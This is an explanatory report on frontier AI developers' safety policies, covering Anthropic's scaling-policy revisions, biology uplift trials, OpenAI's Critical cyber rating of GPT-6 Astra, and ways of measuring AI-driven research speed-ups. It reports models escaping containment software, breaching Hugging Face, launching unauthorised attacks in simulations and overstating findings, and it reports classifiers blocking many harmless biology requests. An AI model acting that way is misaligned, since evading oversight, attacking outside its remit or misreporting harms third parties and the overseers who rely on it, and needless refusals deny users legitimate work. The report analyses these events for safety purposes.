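So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Five people in the internet group succeeded, so the model group would have needed 13 successes, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate, to pass the researchers' significance test. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from about one novice in 15 to one in eight.

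The result does rule out some of what experts expected. In a survey, specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 people in the model group would have finished. Only four did, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%. The experts clearly underestimated how hard the work was, but they may still have been right about how much models help with it, because the ratio of their two predictions, 2.25, is within the trial's interval.

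It is also unclear how well the trial represents a real attempt. The organisers made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work, and not asking anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker could spend more than 156 hours on the work, get better at using the models, or add specialised tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

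The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared. The trial began in June 2025 with Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and OpenAI's o3, among others. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Opus 4.1 four days before. When the researchers published their results six months later, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A trial like this can correct a developer's understanding of an old model, but it takes too long to help the developer decide whether to release a new one.

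### Why the proxy tests looked more alarming

Hong and colleagues had chosen these models for their scores on questions about laboratory protocols, virology and DNA cloning. Similar proxy tests had contributed to the 2025 decisions on safeguards. In Anthropic's own planning trial, people using Opus 4 had scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. The best estimate from the laboratory trial is that people with access to the models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. A ratio of marks isn't directly comparable with a ratio of success rates, and the interval around the laboratory estimate extends past 2.53.

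Proxy tests may overstate the danger because experts write the questions. A novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. In the trial, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

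Sample size could also account for much of the gap. Most measures other than the main one lean towards a benefit, as expected if the models helped moderately but the trial was too small to show it.

It is harder to tell whether a lack of hands-on skill held people back. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques. But the researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on hands-on skill, and it proved much easier. More than half of the internet group managed it, and the models seemed to help most with this task. There were hints of the same thing in Anthropic's eight-person pilot.

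DNA assembly was much harder, and the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for it. People using the models placed their first orders sooner but requested the correct materials about as often as the internet group. A better model might not make these errors of knowledge, and Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology systems already make fewer errors in sequence analysis. The trial is a good reason to be sceptical of proxy scores, but it would be a mistake to discount every later model's scores by the same amount.

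The trial also didn't settle whether Opus 4 had needed the ASL-3 safeguards. The CBRN-3 threshold has no numerical definition of significant help, so even if the researchers had measured an effect of exactly 1.4, people could still have disagreed about whether it was significant.

### Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, six days after the date on the trial paper. Anthropic (2026) admitted that fixed capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risks were low, but passing wasn't enough to show that the risks were high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, and called the results ambiguous too.

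The ambiguity undermined one of the policy's purposes. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But the company could say only that it had been unable to rule out the danger. That justified adding safeguards to its own models, but it was a weak argument for asking others to do the same. Anthropic also complained that governments had moved slowly and that US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

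Other parts of the plan had worked better. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop the ASL-3 classifiers, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

Anthropic also doubted it could provide the stronger safeguards that later thresholds would require. It cited RAND's judgement that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible". It could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply with them, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

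Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In biology, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The stronger security needed to stop most state-backed theft of model weights is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also recommends that developers provide a "strong argument" that a model is safe, rather than specified test results. It acknowledges that companies may disagree about what makes an argument strong.

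### The dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that language. Anthropic argues that if it stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would be unable to do safety research.

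Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains two promises to delay. Anthropic will delay development and release as needed if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Both promises apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, so a model that crossed only a biological threshold would trigger neither. In November 2026 Anthropic announced, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met the AI research threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

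Anthropic can still choose to pause. It later postponed training its next frontier model from November to January to improve safety and security, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They think a pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, and that a report admitting unacceptable risk but justifying a release anyway won't get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency measures. If no company can realistically stop alone, they think Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

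They nevertheless came to view the change more favourably, partly because the old commitment was weaker than it looked. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the commitment was binding, and Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for not correcting them.

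The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, since doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic ruled out CBRN-4 for Opus 4 on thin evidence, which shows why this was a problem. Removing the penalty makes it easier for the company to admit a crossing, but the admission then leads to much less action. Williams and Freund suggest small binding promises that could have replaced some of the lost requirements, such as minimum staffing for safety projects or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

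The policy advocate Nathan Calvin was still criticising Anthropic in October for abandoning its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes the reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who listed decisions that had involved some sacrifice, including strict filtering of biology questions and a delay to the company's Mythos model. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but they don't bind it in future, and Calvin's complaint was about what it has promised to do.

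### Risk Reports, goals and outside review

To compensate for the weaker commitments, Anthropic promised to publish more about its decisions. Every three to six months it must issue a Risk Report covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks in certain areas. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence and the safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models already create similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also approve it.

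These reports go further than the system cards that accompany new models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, lists ways the argument could be wrong, and includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls ambitious but doesn't treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that was at least as effective as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal with an automated system in October 2026, almost three months early. The deadline and clear comparison make the goal more useful than a general promise to improve, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged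 whether it had met it.

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. Anthropic (2026) described the first revision as a clarification of parts of version 3.0 that readers had found unclear.

| Version | Effective date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Rewrote the policy, introduced Risk Reports and the roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
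| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Changed the AI research threshold again, required disclosure of redactions, limited who sees full reports |

The last revision increased transparency to the public but reduced it for employees. Anthropic must now disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. But it has to show the unredacted version to only 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read it. The rest get a version with minimal redactions.

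Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Trust asks for one, though that review can be private. It must also arrange one when a report on a model that has crossed the AI research threshold is so heavily redacted that a public reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see the report with almost no redactions and, unless the review is private, publish their disagreements.

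An early example shows both the value and the limits of such a review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, although METR could disclose when it did so. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to accelerate.

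### How Anthropic applies CB-1 and CB-2

The revised policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold, while CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only a few hundred. Anthropic no longer has thresholds for radiological or nuclear weapons.

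Anthropic recommends that developers be able to stop even well-resourced attackers from misusing or stealing a model that has reached CB-2. Its own, weaker commitment is to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments. Anthropic could therefore announce that a model had reached CB-2 and continue to offer it with less protection than it recommends for the industry.

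In September 2026, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable. Under version 2.2 of the policy, uncertainty about a higher threshold could have required Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, but the current policy has no such requirement.

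Anthropic continued this two-version approach in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and that an older model, Opus 5, answers instead.

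These safeguards cover much more than the narrow set of weapons questions Anthropic targeted in 2025, and they have affected many harmless requests. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Fable 5.2 then blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. If Anthropic is right that the safeguards still stop the dangerous requests, most of the original blocks inconvenienced users without improving safety.

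Anthropic again judged that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2. Part of the evidence was an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on two demanding scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

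This is substantial uplift on computer-based work, from a much newer model than those in the laboratory trial. However, graders and participants estimated the uplift, and saving time does not guarantee a workable design. No team's report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how original its ideas were. Some of the low scores may also reflect problems the teams reported with the software around the model, which Anthropic could fix without training a new model.

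thezvi agrees with the CB-2 decision but asks what result would have led to the opposite one, and doubts that this kind of test will give warning before a model crosses the threshold. When Anthropic tested Opus 4, it had at least published its 2.8× bound, so outsiders could see that it had acted on a lower result.

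## Cyber capability tests and OpenAI's first "Critical" rating

Cybersecurity testers can rely less on proxy tasks than biology testers do. They can tell a model to break into a current web browser in an isolated laboratory and check whether it succeeds. In September 2026, OpenAI used tests of this kind to give GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" rating, the first it had given any model.

### What High and Critical mean

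OpenAI introduced its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It focuses on severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

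- It can find and build working zero-day exploits, from minor to most severe, for many of the hardened systems that society depends on, with nobody guiding it. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system is one with extra protections.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

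A High model could therefore make familiar attacks more common, while a Critical model could make attacks possible that have no ready precedent.

OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated High for cyber capability, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before it uses one internally on a large scale. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development. These rules are stricter than Google's rule for misuse, which leaves internal use and further development out of the safety case.

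A duty that applies during development makes sense for cybersecurity because a model can do damage before any customer has it. Developers let models run code during training and testing, and OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the systems a Critical model might attack. A model that got past OpenAI's isolation and monitoring could also compromise its ability to track and control every other risk. For these reasons, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards in 2025, but promised to update the framework before any model reached that level.

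The Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, but the framework gives nobody outside the company that power.

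The framework allows OpenAI to release a model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High standard "super vague" and points out that the same wording could describe what any dangerous model needs. This is a serious weakness, because two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI later used the phrase "sufficiently minimize" to justify releasing Astra.

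### The British trend and the models that beat it

The best public record of how fast models' cyber abilities are growing comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested frontier models since November 2023. One of its measures is a model's time horizon on cyber tasks, which relies on experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that this time horizon rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete cyber tasks typically requiring more than ten years of experience.

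The institute estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every eight months, and treated this as an upper bound on the doubling time. In May 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months. A time horizon grows 2.8 times in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9 times if it doubles every 4.7 months.

Two models then exceeded even the faster trend. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded at 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 had scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

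The UK AI Security Institute also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several computers, services and vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range that requires a 32-step attack, and GPT-5.5 was the second. Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. But the institute reported that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

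Small gains on individual steps probably explain part of the jump because they compound, as in the ten-step example in the section on Google DeepMind. The effect is stronger over 32 steps if one failure ends the attack.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

Real models can retry a step, so these aren't estimates for any of them.

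Models also did better with more computing power. The institute let them use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. It found that they kept making progress as the allowance grew, and it expected further gains beyond that limit. A trend measured on a small allowance therefore understates what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model. Models from two companies improved at about the same time, so the cause is unlikely to be something only one of them did. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute also saw the gains as extending beyond a single model family.

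Some of the excess may come from the measurement, because the trend line depends on a limited number of models and experts estimated how long the tasks would take people instead of timing them. The institute's results are still good evidence that the eight-month figure had become too slow to use for planning, but they are weaker evidence about damage outside a test. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) that the recent models had brought a "step-change" in cyber capability, but that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding.

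Anthropic had already reported a well-known case from real use in November 2025, when it said it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few important decisions. Claude also overstated some of its findings and reported obtaining login details that didn't work, so the attackers still had to check its results.

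The campaign showed that somebody wanted to use a model this way and partly succeeded, which capability tests can't show. But outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account of its own logs. The campaign also fits OpenAI's description of High better than that of Critical, since the attackers mostly automated familiar methods with common tools.

### OpenAI's decisions from February to September

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity less than three months after Anthropic's report.

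| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and paused Astra work that lacked new controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted its large training run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
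| 3 September | Began releasing Astra with restricted cyber functions |

The August announcement followed the same logic as the company's 2025 biology rating. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a few days of test results and expert assessments had led the company to the Critical rating the night before. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High. For Astra, it introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger protection of the model's weights, and monitoring of every use in which the model could act through tools.

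These measures took extra computing and delayed work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to environments that met the new standard. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a type of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because other OpenAI models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

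OpenAI acted quickly, but it didn't do quite what its framework had described. In 2025 it had committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified a suitable standard, and to updating the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. OpenAI was still planning the update on 18 August, eleven days after it had said that Astra might be Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dated from 2023 and that the company thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building.

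OpenAI decided what a Critical model needed only after Astra existed, while that valuable model was waiting for release. A company in that position has the strongest reason to choose requirements it can meet soon. Detailed requirements would have been hard to write earlier, because nobody had yet studied a model of this kind, and OpenAI arguably met the purpose of the rule by specifying controls and pausing whatever lacked them.

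OpenAI has since described a more general process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting judgements, and the board committee may oversee them.

### The tests behind the rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives the vulnerable code, a short description of the flaw and the developers' fix, and has to turn the flaw into an attack. Graders look for 16 signs of progress, up to running any code the attacker wants. A model that gets that far in one of five attempts receives full marks for that vulnerability.

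Under this scoring, a perfect result is weak evidence of reliability, because a model that succeeded in only 60% of attempts would get full marks on about 99% of the vulnerabilities. ExploitBench also tests known flaws in one component, while the definition of Critical concerns unknown flaws in complete systems.

OpenAI's main worry was contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the answers, or something close to them, in its training data. In one task described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, then recalled a different one from memory and used that to take control. The result therefore measured knowledge of old flaws as well as skill at exploiting a new one.

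OpenAI therefore built a replacement set of 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On this set, Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did and used far fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra also discovered two zero-day vulnerabilities and used them in its attacks. Astra can't have memorised flaws that nobody had published, so these discoveries are better evidence of skill than the perfect score was.

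Other tests showed a similar gap between the two models. In SRE-Bench, a model must work out how a program functions without its source code. Outsiders wrote the 19 programs privately to keep them out of training data. Given four attempts per challenge, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. On a new internal test of software similar to the tools OpenAI uses to contain its models, Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets and Sol one. OpenAI does not rely on that software alone, but the result helps explain why it tightened its internal security.

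The most direct evidence came from assessments in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra real, widely used software to attack in a laboratory. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself working on parts of the problem.

After 29 hours, Astra broke out of a browser's protections and ran code on the computer itself. Experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the defences in the official release. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI reported the flaws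 to the software's maintainers and withheld the products' names.

The experts deserve credit for correcting the browser test. If they had accepted the first result, OpenAI would have claimed success against a hardened browser based on a test of a weaker one.

### Whether Astra met the definition

Irregular, an outside security firm that tests AI models, obtained less dramatic results. It gave Astra 226 challenges involving current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol.

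| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |

Astra found serious zero-day vulnerabilities, including one in a widely used database that could let an attacker run commands on the server. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When Astra exploited a browser's JavaScript engine, for instance, the testers had switched off a protection that ordinary users have. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems".

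Irregular's results are compatible with OpenAI's, even though a Critical rating requires success against many hardened systems. OpenAI used its highest reasoning setting and let Astra work for more than a day, and Irregular's elite category had only seven challenges. By the earlier calculation for failed tests, seven failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 35%. Astra's two successes in OpenAI's tests also show that it can sometimes do what it didn't do in Irregular's.

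It is harder to judge whether Astra meets the definition's requirement of "many" systems. OpenAI described complete attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. Both are demanding targets, and the flaws Astra found elsewhere make it likely that it would succeed against others. But two systems are not many, and neither attack is much evidence that Astra could break into power stations or banks. OpenAI didn't specify how many systems would satisfy the definition, so it had to make a judgement.

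OpenAI was right to choose the higher rating. Billions of people use browsers and operating systems, so a model that can break into either on its own is dangerous even if it fails elsewhere. Test results are also a lower bound on a model's ability. And if OpenAI had waited until Astra had broken into a long list of systems, it would have spent that time developing a possibly Critical model under High safeguards. The rating was cautious, but OpenAI had strong evidence for it, and much more than it had for ChatGPT agent's biology rating a year earlier.

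### Seven months of warning

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating 208 days after its first High one. Although the company did not design the High rating as an alert threshold, it worked much like one, because the company knew from it that Critical was the next level to prepare for.

It did not say how far away that level was. As a rough illustration, suppose that the difficulty of the tasks separating High from Critical can be expressed as a time horizon, and that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. They would have grown 2.8 times in the seven months. A planner still using the institute's estimate of eight months per doubling would have expected that growth to take about a year, and would have had the safeguards ready five months late.

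OpenAI acted on the warning much more fully in its protections against misuse than in its security during development. It had strengthened those protections with every major release since February, and they were largely in place when they were needed for Astra. But in August, OpenAI had to pause work because not all of it had the necessary isolation and monitoring. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved in the Hugging Face breach because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

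OpenAI began the release only 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical. This final warning left enough time to extend and test existing protections, but hardly enough for outsiders to check the company's reasoning. The interval could have been longer if OpenAI had written its Critical standard after the February rating, when it had reason to do so because of the promise in its framework.

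### Restricted tools and the defenders who need them

OpenAI did not release all of Astra's abilities to everyone. The ordinary version refuses most requests to develop cyberattacks, and separate monitoring models can block dangerous answers. The company planned to give advanced functions first to a small group of testers and then to vetted security workers, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

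| Type of task Astra completed | Ordinary version | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test an organisation's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed all tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. Even then, it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests that included activity outside the programme's purpose.

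These limits match the evidence fairly well. In tests, Astra was unusually good at turning flaws into working attacks, and the ordinary version restricts that ability most firmly. The case is weaker on whether the limits hold against people who try to get round them. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once.

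That figure doesn't account for the other safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring models check answers separately, OpenAI can ban users for repeated attempts, and a serious attack would need many useful answers. Four outside firms looked for jailbreaks that defeated the whole system without making the model much less capable, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new ones, which it says it has dealt with. Attackers will have more time than the testers did, and by late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it had tested.

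Other critics were more concerned about what Astra might do without a malicious user, a danger that limits on who may use its cyber functions don't address. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by Socket, a company that sells software security, argued that good behaviour in OpenAI's tests didn't establish that Astra would stay within its instructions everywhere. The UK AI Security Institute reported in late September that Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

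Defenders, by contrast, complained that the limits were too strict. A security team that discovers hundreds of flaws needs to know which ones an attacker could use, and the quickest way to find out is often to build a proof-of-concept exploit. The ordinary version of Astra almost never builds one. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said that the capabilities would help defenders, but that without safeguards "they could also make attackers more effective". The company also warned that its checks might interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

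The case for restricting access first is that attackers can use a new exploit immediately, while defenders have to write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine, so a public release would probably have helped attackers sooner. But keeping the tools from defenders also does more harm as time passes, because other developers will catch up. Using outside data, the institute estimated that models anyone can download were four to eight months behind the best closed models. If that gap held for cyber skills, attackers could have a downloadable model as capable as Astra between January and May 2027, without OpenAI's monitoring or account bans.

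The gap may be wider for complete attacks. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. The institute also found a larger difference on its ranges than on narrower tasks, though it considered the ranges weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. Even so, OpenAI's restrictions are best seen as giving defenders a head start of uncertain length. Defenders benefit only if they get Daybreak Blue early enough to find and patch the flaws, so OpenAI has good reason to expand that programme quickly while keeping the limits on everyone else.

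## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

OpenAI had seven months between its first High cyber rating and its first Critical one. It would have had less time if its models had been improving faster, and AI that does AI research could speed up that improvement. Developers track this ability as a risk in its own right because it could shorten the time they have to notice and respond to every other danger. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

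The process could also reinforce itself, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The worry, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that each new model does more of the work on its successor, so the successor arrives sooner and the developer has less time to check that the current model is safe. Suppose a developer builds its first model in six months, builds each later one in 20% less time than the one before, and always needs two months for safety tests. It builds the sixth model in just under two months, before it has finished testing the fifth, and every later model also arrives before the previous one has been fully tested.

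### How much acceleration is too much

A single model meets Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI doubles the company's pace of progress. Zinner explains that the policy compares the current pace with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has made without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

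OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model High in AI self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by a research agent better than any human scientist, or by generational improvements, such as from o1 to o3, taking a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's strictest rules for this risk may therefore start to apply long after a model reaches Anthropic's threshold.

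A measured speed-up reveals acceleration only after it has happened. Google's acceleration level has the same drawback, but Anthropic can also declare its threshold met if it expects a doubling. That gives an earlier warning, though a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a result.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known public measure of progress towards automated research is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR first times skilled contractors on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. For tasks without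 reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

METR then runs each model six times on every task, records how often the model succeeds, and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results. The curve falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. The horizontal axis shows task length, measured as the time a human needs, on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling covers the same distance. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

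If *d* is the number of doublings between a model's 50% horizon and the length of a task, the curve gives

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(*kd*))

where *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Two points on the curve are enough to find *k*. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. In METR's original results it was 289 minutes, and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes.

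The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter one, or 3.42 doublings. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by 3.42 gives a *k* of about 0.41 per doubling. A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^(0.41 × 1.73)), or about 33%.

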